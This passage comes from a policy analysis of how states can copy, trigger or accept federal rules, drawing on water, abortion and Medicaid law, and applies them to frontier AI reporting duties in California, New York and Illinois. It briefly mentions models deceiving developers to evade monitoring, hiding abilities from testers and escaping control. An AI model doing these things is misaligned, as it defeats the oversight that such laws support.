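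Water politics also played a part. The EDF (2019), an environmental group, was in talks over the Bay-Delta, the river system that supplies water to much of the state. It rejected Newsom's argument that the talks needed a veto to make progress.

Newsom is partly right about new authority, since an agency that can already write strict rules gains little from permission to copy old ones. But the agency does not have to use that power. A legislature that wants a duty to survive has to require agencies to keep it, as SB 288 does.

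The scientific objection matters more for AI. If a copied standard is only a floor, an agency with better evidence can set a stricter one. A floor becomes a problem when new evidence favours a rule that is not clearly stricter or weaker. A rule about when to pump water past migrating fish may be like that, and so are many rules about how to test an AI model.

### Oregon's duty to watch

The Oregon Legislature passed *HB 2250* (2019) at the request of Governor Kate Brown. The law sets a baseline of 19 January 2017, the day before Trump's first inauguration, for the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act and the regulations under them. It requires the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) and health authority to regularly assess final federal changes and decide whether any leaves federal standards "significantly less protective" than the baseline, rather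 than copying the old standards directly.

The health authority must then itself take the action needed to keep protection at the baseline. The DEQ only has to inform the state's Environmental Quality Commission and recommend action, and the commission decides.

The Senate passed the bill 16 to 12, and opponents called it an expensive but empty political stunt, according to Capital Press' *Oregon Legislature approves environmental ‘rollback’ bill*. However, *HB 2250 A Staff Measure Summary* (Patrino, 2019) recorded no fiscal impact.

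In November 2019, *Oregon's Environmental Protection Act* (Whitman and Bhatia, 2019) gave the commission a tracker covering 14 federal topics and a report on the first completed rollback. The EPA had replaced the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants, with a rule that the DEQ found significantly less protective. The DEQ recommended only that the state monitor the new rule and keep suing. Oregon's programs needed no changes because its one coal plant was due to close in 2020 and state law already required coal-free electricity by 2035.

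That finding also exposed a flaw in the drafting. The baseline covers federal standards "in effect" on 19 January 2017, but the Supreme Court had suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016. The DEQ treated the plan as part of the baseline anyway. A company facing a costly state rule would probably have disputed this.

Two months later, *Oregon's Environmental Protection Act* (Whitman, 2020) considered the repeal of a 2015 rule that had clarified which waters the Clean Water Act protects. The DEQ found the older definition "less protective" but recommended no immediate action because another federal rule was coming. In response to the withdrawal of California's vehicle waiver, it recommended helping with the lawsuit and continuing to enforce Oregon's zero-emission vehicle rule.

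The most practical response came from Oregon at the end of 2020 and relied on older state law. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets states review projects that need a federal permit. In June 2020, a new federal definition of the waters covered by the Act ended the permit requirement for some streams and wetlands, and with it the state's review of those projects. Oregon already banned unauthorised pollution of any state water. Whitman and Green (2020), in *Federal Waters of the U.S. and Clean Water Act Section 401 rules*, describe how the state's Department of Environmental Quality began issuing individual orders to developers that imposed much the same review, including public notice. The orders were in use within about five months.

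The same gap reopened after *Sackett*. Oregon DEQ (2026), commenting on proposed changes to the Section 401 rules, pointed to a separate federal proposal to narrow the definition again. It warned that Oregon would have fewer projects to review and that "important beneficial use and antidegradation protections will be lost". A state duty that depends on a federal permit lapses when the permit is no longer required. An AI law requiring developers to send the state "a copy of each report filed with Commerce" would have the same defect, because a developer that files nothing with Commerce would have no report to send the state.

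By December 2025, Oregon DEQ's *Federal Rollback Tracking* (2025) covered seven federal topics, and the agency had responded mainly with comments, testimony and further monitoring. The strongest protection was a law Oregon already had. The EPA was proposing to end nearly all federal greenhouse gas reporting, but Oregon runs its own reporting program, which DEQ said would keep supplying most of the data the state uses.

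HB 2250 also could not restore a power Oregon had lost. The state had copied California's vehicle standards, and its DEQ eased enforcement of two of them for the 2026 model year while Congress's cancellation of California's waivers was in dispute.

Oregon's law gave the state early warning and a public record of each rollback, at little cost. It did not produce new binding rules on its own in these cases, partly because the agency could respond to a finding that a change was "significantly less protective" by suing. A drafter who wants binding rules should require a replacement rule by a set date. The next section explains how to make that replacement automatic.

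### What states did after Sackett

*Sackett* is the best test of whether states fill a federal gap when nobody has copied the federal rule in advance. Just after the decision, the Environmental Law Institute found that 24 states relied entirely on the Clean Water Act to protect the wetlands and streams that the decision removed from its coverage. Another 19 protected many of these waters under their own laws, and seven protected some.

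A year later, the Environmental Integrity Project's *One Year After Key Supreme Court Decision* (2024) also counted 24 states with gaps, though only 21 states appear on both lists. Eighteen of the 24 required no permit to fill the excluded wetlands, and the other six required one only on the coast. Some states had laws against setting standards stricter than the federal ones, some limited their programs to coastal waters, and others had never set up a program.

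The group also compared its list with a brief in which 25 states urged the Supreme Court to narrow the federal law. In it, they claimed that states "have not hesitated to flex their authority" over water, but 14 of the 25 had no permit requirement for the wetlands they had helped to remove from federal protection.

Most of the gaps are still open. By May 2026, only Colorado and New Mexico had passed new wetland laws, according to *Three years after Sackett, state wetland laws a mixed bag* (Willson, 2026). A few states, such as Washington, had strengthened existing programs, while North Carolina, Tennessee, Louisiana and Indiana had cut protection. About half the country had state protection before the ruling, and in the three years after it, only two of the 24 states on the institute's list filled the gap.

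AI may not follow the same pattern. Wetland laws restrict a state's own builders and farmers, while most states have no frontier developer of their own to object to an AI law. But the White House has lobbied hard against state AI laws. The wetland record is still a warning to legislatures that plan to wait for a federal repeal before acting.

New Mexico's governor signed SB 21 in April 2025, almost two years after *Sackett*, according to High Country News' *Western states step up to save their wetlands*. The bill used the waters that the Clean Water Act protected before *Sackett* as its baseline, according to Inside Climate News' *New Study Shows Extreme and Far-Reaching Impacts of Sackett Ruling*.

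### What Colorado built, and what it cost

Colorado moved faster, and its law is the closest model for an AI copying clause. *Sackett* had weakened federal safeguards for an estimated two thirds of the state's rivers and wetlands, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Colorado Moves to Restore Water Safeguards After Federal Rollback* (2025). The state had relied on the Army Corps of Engineers to issue permits for filling them and had no permit program of its own.

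The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1379* (2024) required the state's Water Quality Control Commission to write rules by the end of 2025 that are at least as protective as the federal wetland guidelines "in effect as of the effective date of this section". That phrase fixes the minimum, so later federal changes cannot lower it. The commission must strengthen its rules if evidence at a public hearing shows that the guidelines are not protecting state waters. Anyone may petition for a hearing, though the commission can refuse.

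The commission approved the rules 9 to 0 in December 2025, after 48 meetings, according to Wyoming Public Media (2025). Environmental groups did not get a broad "public interest" test, which industry opposed. They did get clearer language on wetlands near irrigation ditches, according to Water Education Colorado's *In historic vote, water regulators approve first-ever “Waters of Colorado” protection rules*. The statute already exempted small disturbances and some farm and canal work.

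Even then the program was not complete. Holland & Hart's *Colorado Launches State Dredge-and-Fill Program (Regulation 87)* (2026) reported in August that the state would issue temporary permits until the end of that month and planned to start issuing its standard general permits on 1 September. The general permits would start about three years and three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, even though Colorado acted quickly and with support from both parties. The law firm also warned that the agency's workload could make approvals hard to get.

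The program is cheap by the standards of state government. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated about $546,000 in the first year and $573,000 a year after that, with 4.7 full-time staff handling a presumed 110 projects a year. That comes to roughly $5,200 a project. Permit fees would cover about $190,000 of the annual cost. The legislature's larger appropriation, $747,639 and 8.7 positions, matches two years of direct costs and staffing, less one year of fees.

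A rival bill, which died in committee, would have set up a new division in the Department of Natural Resources. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2024) estimated that it would cost about $3.7 million in its first year, and had estimated in an earlier note that it would need 23.5 positions (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2024). Building on an existing water agency saved money, though the bills also differed in other ways. An AI law has fewer such agencies to build on.

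Colorado had another advantage that AI regulators lack, because builders had a reason to want its new permit program. Legislators found that without one, state law would have prohibited the projects that federal permits used to authorise. No state bans the release of a frontier model by default, so developers gain nothing comparable from a state reporting system. This may help explain why the water law passed with votes from both parties, and why Colorado kept it but not the AI Act it passed the same month.

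### A clause that copies an AI safety duty

At the end of 2026 no binding federal duty to test or report on frontier models exists for a state to copy. Suppose that Commerce issues a rule in 2027 requiring developers to report the results of their safety tests, and that Congress lets states be stricter. A state could adopt this clause early in 2028:

> (a) A developer that offers a frontier model in this state shall file with the attorney general every report that the federal rule, as it appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations on 1 January 2028, would require, whether or not that rule remains in force.
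>
> (b) Under this section, the attorney general has every power that the rule gives to a federal agency, and shall keep reports confidential to the same extent.
>
> (c) Within 30 days the attorney general shall publish the rule, and every document it refers to, as they stood on that date.

The words "would require" in paragraph (a) keep the state duty independent of any federal filing, unlike Oregon's water reviews, which were vulnerable because they depended on one. Referring to the published text avoids a dispute over whether a suspended rule was "in effect". But the state might then copy a requirement that a court had suspended for good reason, so legislators should check for lawsuits before they pick a date. The date should also fall before the vote, because a future date would have legislators adopt text that nobody has written yet.

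### How the copy ages and how review repairs it

The clause will start to go wrong within a few years, even if nobody attacks it. A state that had copied Biden's reporting duties on 19 January 2025 would have run into this problem.

The threshold of 10^26 computing operations would become outdated first. If developers learn to reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, smaller companies will cross it with models that nobody considers dangerous, and the state will spend its time reading their reports.

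The order's short list of dangers to test for would become outdated too. A frozen list would not include tests of whether a model hides its abilities from its testers. Some tests on the list might also become so easy that every new model gets the same score, and officials could no longer use the results to tell models apart.

The effect of a fixed copy can also change if the text refers to outside documents. Biden's order tied the test reports to guidance that NIST had not yet written. If the copied text refers to "NIST guidance" without a date, NIST could weaken the state duty by rewriting the document, or make the duty unclear by withdrawing it. Paragraph (c) addresses this by preserving the documents, but they will also become outdated.

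The repair is to keep the duty fixed and schedule a review of its technical parts:

> (d) The attorney general shall review the thresholds, definitions and tests in the copied rule every 12 months, after a public hearing. The attorney general may add to them, or replace any of them with one that the evidence shows will identify the same danger at least as well.
>
> (e) No change may end the duty to report, or exempt a developer that trains models as capable as those the rule covered on the baseline date.
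>
> (f) The existing version applies until a replacement takes effect.

The idea for paragraph (d) came from Colorado's hearing, but Colorado's commission can only add to the federal minimum. The same limit on AI rules would keep obsolete tests in the law forever, so paragraph (d) allows replacements, as SB 288 does for air rules that prove unworkable. A hostile or underfunded office could use a replacement to weaken the rule, so the legislature could also copy SB 288's requirement that a second body approve the change. Paragraph (e) limits the damage if both bodies get it wrong.

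People will disagree about whether a new test is "at least as good", and developers will often know more than the state. The public record of the hearing helps, because outside researchers can dispute a company's evidence and a court can check whether any evidence supported the change. Companies may argue that the review delegates too much power, but courts are generally more willing to let a state's own agency apply a standard set by the legislature than to let another government write the text.

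Oregon's experience suggests that requiring a hearing may not be enough, because an agency can hold one, find a problem and recommend only monitoring. The clause could also give the attorney general 90 days after each hearing to adopt a change or publish reasons for refusing, and let any resident ask a court to enforce that deadline.

Federal rules sometimes improve, and a copy with a fixed date misses the improvements. The legislature can adopt them by passing a one-line amendment that replaces "1 January 2028" with a later date. It should first compare the old and new federal texts, since the newer rule may add a useful test but drop a duty elsewhere.

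## Writing a trigger that fires when it should

Oregon's rollback law required officials to watch for weaker federal rules but did not require them to respond. A trigger law removes that discretion because the duty starts when a specified outside event happens. The drafter has to choose the event, who declares that it has happened, how long after that the duties start, what the duties are, and what conditions end them.

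Two groups of American laws are useful precedents for drafting a trigger, whatever one thinks of their aims. Thirteen states passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected a right to abortion. The Court did so on 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Thirteen states also have laws to end or review their expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, if the federal government pays a smaller share of the cost. That has not happened, but Congress cut Medicaid in other ways in 2025.

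### Which event counts

The Supreme Court announces a decision in an opinion, and its clerk issues a formal judgment about a month later. The *Dobbs* judgment came on 26 July, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court judgment triggers abortion bans in states, legislative action in others* (2022). Some states had tied their bans to the decision and others to the judgment, so laws written for the same event started up to two months apart. The table shows when the bans were due to start.

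| State | What started the ban | Date due | Days after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, Louisiana, South Dakota | The decision itself | 24 June | 0 |
| Mississippi | Attorney general's certification, then 10 days | 7 July | 13 |
| Wyoming | Attorney general's review, governor's certification, then 5 days | 27 July (a judge blocked it) | 33 |
| North Dakota | Attorney general's certification of the judgment, then 30 days | 28 July, then 26 August (a judge blocked it both times) | 34, then 63 |
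| Idaho, Tennessee, Texas | The judgment, then 30 days | 25 August | 62 |

The fastest law to take effect was automatic, and so was one of the slowest. For these states, the choice of event and waiting period mattered more than whether an official had to certify anything. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas clinics had already stopped providing abortions in late June because they feared prosecution under statutes older than *Roe*, so those statutes deterred them during the waiting period.

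North Dakota's abortion ban was delayed by about a month because the attorney general, Drew Wrigley, certified it too early. The ban was to start 30 days after he certified "the issuance of the judgment", but when he did so on 28 June, the US Supreme Court had issued only its opinion. The state's one abortion clinic sued, and Judge Bruce Romanick blocked the ban the day before it was due to start. The Hill's *Judge blocks North Dakota’s trigger abortion ban* quotes his point that a rehearing, though very rare, was still possible before the judgment. Wrigley certified again, which moved the start date to 26 August. By then the clinic had been able to move to Minnesota without interrupting its services, according to MPR News' *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion* (2022). Romanick then blocked the ban a second time while the clinic's constitutional challenge went ahead.

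Idaho had a second trigger in a 2021 law banning abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Any federal appeals court could set it off by upholding a similar law. On 20 July 2022 the federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld Georgia's law, so lawyers at Reed Smith thought Idaho's might take effect on 19 August, six days before the state's main ban.

A trigger tied to "the repeal of the federal incident-reporting rule" would invite the same disputes. The repeal could date from the agency's announcement, the publication of its final decision, the day that decision takes effect or the end of any lawsuit. To cover a court setting the rule aside, the drafter also has to say which court counts and whether a temporary order is enough.

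### The danger of watching one number

Most of the Medicaid triggers depend on a single percentage, the federal share of the cost. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a state can extend Medicaid to more low-income adults and the federal government pays 90% of the cost. *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, lists 13 expansion states with a trigger. According to *Which states have trigger laws to automatically end Medicaid expansion*, an online insurance guide, ten would end the expansion: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Montana, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Utah and Virginia. Idaho, Iowa and New Mexico would review it. The threshold is 90% in every state except Arizona, which uses 80%. More than 3 million people would lose coverage if the ten triggers fired.

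In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that cut Medicaid heavily but did not change the 90% rate. It requires many adults in the expansion to prove that they work or qualify for an exemption, makes states check eligibility more often, and limits the taxes on hospitals that states use to pay their share. The law did not set off any of the triggers, and all 13 states still had the expansion in May 2026. The triggers were meant to protect state budgets from federal cuts, but most could not be set off by this kind of cut.

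Congress had also considered capping federal spending per person, which would have reduced the federal share in practice while the official rate stayed at 90%. *How Would Changes to Federal Medicaid Expansion Funding Impact People* (2025), from CCF, a Georgetown University centre that studies health coverage, found it far from clear whether a cap would have set off most triggers. Virginia has a better argument that a cap would set off its trigger, which covers any federal change that reduces federal support by altering the funding method in effect on 1 January 2024. State officials decide whether support has been reduced.

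**North Carolina's second trigger.** Besides the usual 90% test, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2023-7* (2023) requires the expansion to end if a list of sources, mainly payments from hospitals, cannot cover the whole state share. Baxley (2025) reported that state officials first thought the expansion was safe because the 90% rate would not change. Then Jay Ludlam, who runs the state's Medicaid program, looked again at the House version of the budget bill. Checking whether people worked would cost money, a freeze on hospital taxes would stop the state from raising that money, and using any ordinary state funds could end coverage for more than 670,000 people.

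The legislature avoided that outcome in April 2026 by having public hospitals pay more. KFF's *A Closer Look at North Carolina’s Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026) puts the new administrative costs at a one-time $14.3 million plus $44.4 million a year. The second trigger detected a federal change that the 90% test missed, but it also nearly ended the expansion over these administrative costs. A broader trigger catches more rollbacks and produces more false alarms.

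Narrow triggers can also fire when they shouldn't. In 2025 Congress considered lowering the 90% rate for states that used their own money to cover undocumented immigrants. KFF's *Proposed Medicaid Federal Match Penalty for States that Have Expanded Coverage* pointed out that this could have ended the entire expansion in Utah and Illinois. The proposal did not become law, but Utah rewrote its trigger. Under the Utah Legislature's *Medicaid Amendments* (2026), if a separate program that receives less than $50 million a year in state funds would cause the rate to fall, the state must end that program first.

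### Errors in both directions for an AI rule

A trigger tied only to a 72-hour federal reporting deadline would have the same weakness as the 90% test. The federal government could keep the deadline but redefine "incident" so that few events qualify, or exempt most developers. It could also leave the rule unchanged and stop reading the reports.

Non-enforcement is the hardest of these to measure. If an agency has imposed no fines for a year, it may have stopped enforcing the rules, or every developer may be obeying them. The drafter therefore needs to track something a working agency does regularly and on record, such as responding to reports. The period of inactivity that fires the trigger has to be longer than ordinary interruptions. A 30-day test would have fired during the 43-day federal shutdown of late 2025. California's labour law generally used six months for stalled federal cases,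 and a court blocked that part only because federal law left no room for state rules on the subject.

Wording such as "if the federal rule is amended" causes the opposite error. An agency amends its rule even when it only corrects a cross-reference or moves a section to another part of the code, and every developer would then owe the state a second report. Besides the cost of those reports, a false alarm gives a company easy grounds for a first lawsuit and makes the next notice less credible.

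The harm from a false trigger or a missed one varies by field. If a Medicaid trigger fires wrongly, sick people lose their insurance. If an AI reporting trigger fires wrongly, some large companies file duplicate reports until an official corrects the mistake, but a missed rollback could leave a state unaware of a serious incident. The drafter of a reporting duty can therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than a health official would. The case for accepting them is weaker when the duty delays the release of a model.

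### Who declares that the event has happened

A law with an automatic trigger takes effect without anyone having to act, so nobody can block it by refusing, though companies and officials may disagree about whether it is in force. Having an official certify that the trigger has been met settles that question, but only if the official is willing to certify.

According to KQED, seven of the 13 abortion laws needed some form of certification. The Conversation's *What triggers the ‘trigger laws’ that could ban abortions?* compares their designs. In Missouri, the attorney general, the governor or the two houses of the legislature could each make the declaration, so one reluctant official could not stop it. Wyoming required two officials to act in sequence, and either could have delayed the ban. Mississippi's attorney general had to find that *Roe* had fallen and predict that a court would probably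 uphold the state's ban.

These officials mostly wanted their laws to take effect. By 5 July, according to The 19th (2022), every state that needed certification had it except Wyoming. AI laws may not be certified as quickly, since an attorney general may belong to the party whose president repealed the federal rule. A safer clause would require the official to confirm a fact by a deadline, with the duty starting anyway if the deadline passes.

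The clause must also make clear whether the event ends something automatically or only allows the legislature to end it. In March 2025 South Dakota's legislature voted to put a state constitutional amendment on the 2026 ballot, which would add a 90% federal funding test to the state's Medicaid expansion. Attorney General Marty Jackley wrote in the ballot title that the amendment "repeals" the coverage if federal funding falls. Below that title, in the South Dakota Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet* (2026), the amendment's sponsors wrote that it would "NOT automatically end Medicaid expansion". One of them, Will Mortenson, called the title and explanation "100% inaccurate" in KFGO's *South Dakota ballot measure could auto-repeal Medicaid expansion, attorney general says* (2026). Voters rejected the amendment on 3 November 2026 (Wetsch, 2026, *Citizenship voting, unclaimed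 property issues pass*), so no court had to decide which reading was right.

### How soon the duty starts, what it requires and what ends it

A waiting period gives companies time to prepare but leaves a gap in protection. The Medicaid laws vary widely. Illinois must end eligibility by the end of the third month after the month in which the rate falls, Arkansas must move people out within 120 days, and Arizona sets no period. North Carolina's law is a useful model. The state's health secretary must start the process of ending coverage on learning that the rate will fall, but coverage cannot end before the lower rate takes effect. A state AI law can use the same approach, because federal agencies often publish a change before it takes effect.

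Officials also need to prepare before a trigger fires. When Business Insider asked officials in the 13 states with abortion trigger laws for their implementation plans, only one agency in one state supplied a written plan, according to The Conversation. An AI law could require the attorney general, within six months of passage, to prepare the reporting form and a secure way to submit it, whether or not the trigger ever fires.

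A trigger works better if it immediately starts only the duties that a company can perform at once. A developer that has been filing federal incident reports can send the same report to the state the next day. It could not arrange an independent audit that quickly, so an audit duty would need a later start date.

The legislature also has to say when the state duty ends. If it ended as soon as the federal rule was reinstated, companies would have to change their procedures each time a federal agency repealed or reinstated the rule. The legislature can avoid this by ending the duty only after the restored rule has been in effect for some months.

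### A trigger for incident reports

Suppose that in 2027 Commerce requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that Congress lets states be stricter. A state that does not want duplicate reports could pass an equivalent duty, called Section 4 here, and keep it dormant with this clause:

> (a) Section 4 takes effect if any of these events happens to the federal incident-reporting rule in force on 1 January 2028:
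>
> (1) a repeal, amendment, suspension or court order frees a developer from reporting any kind of incident that the rule covered on that date;
>
> (2) the time allowed for a report becomes longer than 72 hours; or
>
> (3) the federal agency announces that it will not enforce the rule, or gives no substantive response to any report for 180 days in a row, during which developers file at least three reports.
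>
> (b) A change that neither reduces what developers must report nor gives them longer to report it is not an event.
>
> (c) The attorney general shall publish a notice of the event within 10 days, counted from the official publication of the federal change for events under (a)(1) and (a)(2). If the attorney general misses the deadline for an event under (a)(1) or (a)(2), Section 4 takes effect without a notice.
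>
> (d) Section 4 takes effect 15 days after the official publication of a change under (a)(1) or (a)(2), or 5 days after a notice under (a)(3), but never before the federal change takes effect.
>
> (e) Within 15 days after Section 4 takes effect, each developer shall report any earlier incident that the rule covered on 1 January 2028 and that it has not reported to the federal agency since the event. No penalty applies for failing to report it sooner.
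>
> (f) The attorney general shall suspend Section 4 after finding, at a public hearing, that the federal rule again requires everything it required on 1 January 2028 and that the agency has enforced it for 180 days.

Paragraph (b) excludes clerical edits and improvements, so shortening the federal deadline from 72 hours to 48 would not trigger the state duty. Paragraph (a)(1) depends on what a developer no longer has to report, just as Virginia's trigger depends on whether support has fallen, so it covers exemptions and narrower definitions as well as repeal. It would also cover a short court suspension, a false alarm the state might tolerate.

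Paragraph (a)(3) is the weakest. The state needs to know when the federal agency stops responding, so the act should require developers from the start to tell the attorney general each quarter how many reports they filed and when the agency replied. The agency could still defeat the test by answering one report every 179 days. A test based on the share of reports answered would be harder to defeat but would cause more disputes over what counts as an answer. If the attorney general ignores the evidence, residents should be able to ask a court to order a decision, because no official act marks the day enforcement stopped.

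### Counting the days without a duty

The gap is the time before the event counts as a trigger, plus the time to make a decision, plus the notice period for companies, minus any advance warning from the federal government, with a minimum of zero.

Suppose Commerce weakens its rule on 1 March 2029. The change can take effect the day it is published, because the usual 30-day wait for federal regulations does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction. The table compares three versions of the clause, each giving companies five days' notice. The first takes effect automatically, without certification. The second gives the attorney general 10 days to certify, as in the clause above. The third sets no deadline, and the attorney general takes 90 days.

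| Federal change | Automatic effect | Certification within 10 days | Certification after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal effective on publication | 5 days | 15 days | 95 days |
| Repeal published 30 days ahead | 0 days | 0 days | 65 days |
| Rule stays on paper, but the agency stops responding | 185 days | 195 days | 275 days |

The 10-day deadline makes the gap only slightly longer than automatic effect would, and it gives companies an official notice. Leaving the deadline out makes the gap much longer. The 185 days in the third row are mostly the 180-day test itself, and that figure is optimistic, since without a certifying official developers would dispute whether the duty had started at all. In that row the federal duty still exists, so during the gap developers may report to an agency that does nothing.

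If developers had 24 reportable incidents a year, about one would fall in a 15-day gap and six in a 95-day gap. Under paragraph (e), the state would eventually learn of them, but too late for an urgent response. Cutting the 180-day test to 90 days would shorten the gap under certification to 105 days, but the trigger might then fire when an agency is merely short of staff.

### Whether the legislature should decide afresh

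Critics object that a trigger law lets past legislators govern circumstances they never saw. Truthout's *Overturning Roe Would Immediately Activate Abortion Penalties in 13 States* calls such laws a threat to democratic legitimacy, partly because voters lose the usual chance to hold legislators to account. The New Republic adds that the drafters of the abortion laws did not fully foresee how reproductive medicine would change. South Dakota passed its ban in 2005, 17 years before it took effect. With the same delay, an AI trigger law passed today could take effect in 2043, when its definitions would be useless.

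Without a trigger, a legislature has to hold a new vote after a rollback, which leaves a gap, sometimes a permanent one. Indiana had no trigger law and called a special session after *Dobbs*. Its new abortion law took effect 83 days after the ruling. West Virginia's two chambers were still disagreeing about criminal penalties at the end of July. Both legislatures had majorities that wanted to act quickly. After *Sackett*, only two of the 24 states that had relied entirely on federal wetland law passed their own within three years.

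A trigger also doesn't prevent a later legislature from changing its mind. Michigan adopted a Medicaid trigger in 2013 and removed it after Democrats took control of the state, as Good Morning America reported. Utah's 2026 rewrite gives lawmakers time to decide. If the federal rate falls, the expansion continues until the day after the next regular legislative session ends, and the health department has 60 days after learning of the cut to propose ways to keep the expansion. A Georgetown CCF analyst who has watched state legislatures for more than 25 years doubts that lawmakers facing a large federal cut would simply follow the trigger's wording.

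The disagreement is therefore about what should happen while the legislature decides. In Utah, existing coverage continues during that time. For AI incident reports, the equivalent is to let the state duty start at once and debate it afterwards, because it is easier to cancel a reporting duty than to recover information that was never reported. The objection about age is stronger, but an expiry date on the dormant clause would meet it. If the trigger has not fired within five years, the legislature would have to renew the clause to keep it, and would probably update its definitions. The state then risks losing the protection because the legislature neglects to renew it, which is a real drawback but a smaller one than enforcing outdated definitions.

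A drafter who finds even 15 days too long can put the state duty in force from the start and add an equivalence clause. California's frontier law already requires the state to withdraw its recognition of a federal rule that has become weaker.

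## Accepting federal compliance only while it stays strict: the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each impose an ongoing reporting duty and include an equivalence clause, which accepts compliance with a federal rule as long as that rule is about as strict as the state's. The clauses differ most in what happens after the federal rule is weakened. In Illinois, a developer may be able to keep relying on the weakened rule.

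### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the legislature rewrote in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its largest duties begin a year later.

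All three laws share much of their wording and put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

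| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but it must describe the company's practices "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
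| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the large developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state agency agrees to |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred | Same as New York |
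| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
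| Who can sue for it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years and a share of the office's costs; $1,000 a day for not filing | Statement every year and a share of the agency's costs; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Federal rules the state can accept | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting only, with copies to the state | Potentially the whole act |

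The shared definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that discovered a theft of weights before anyone was hurt would probably not have to report it. The whistleblower chapter of California's act uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, so broader wording was available.

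The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, but the million-dollar penalties apply only to large ones. Large developers can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can punish a company for breaking its framework, but it has no express power to reject a weak one.

These laws would replace only part of what Biden's executive order required. They require published summaries of risk assessments when a model comes out and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. They don't require developers to report training plans, the location of computing clusters or full red-team results.

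### What New York gave up

New York's first version was stricter. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators repealed and replaced the whole article.

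*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, describes several provisions that the amended act dropped. The first version barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit, protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered models that a company made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a more powerful one.

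The legislature also required developers to publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of internal risks, and give 24 hours' notice of imminent danger. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that limiting the act to models developed or operated in New York may help it withstand legal challenges.

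The ban on unreasonably risky releases is the largest loss. It was the only duty in any version of these three laws that set a general safety standard a model had to meet before release. A state cannot use the amended text to preserve such a standard if Congress enacts one and later repeals it.

The audit requirement came back in Illinois within months. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the three states' framework duties are similar, officials in California and New York will be able to use the Illinois findings. A state that drops a duty can therefore still get information from it, as long as another state keeps the duty and requires publication.

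### California's equivalence clause

Under section 22757.13(h), the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require developers to report to California.

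Under subdivision (i), a developer can then declare to the office that it intends to comply by following the designated federal rule. After that, the state treats the developer as meeting California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and breaking those requirements violates California law. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. Subdivision (j) requires the office to revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

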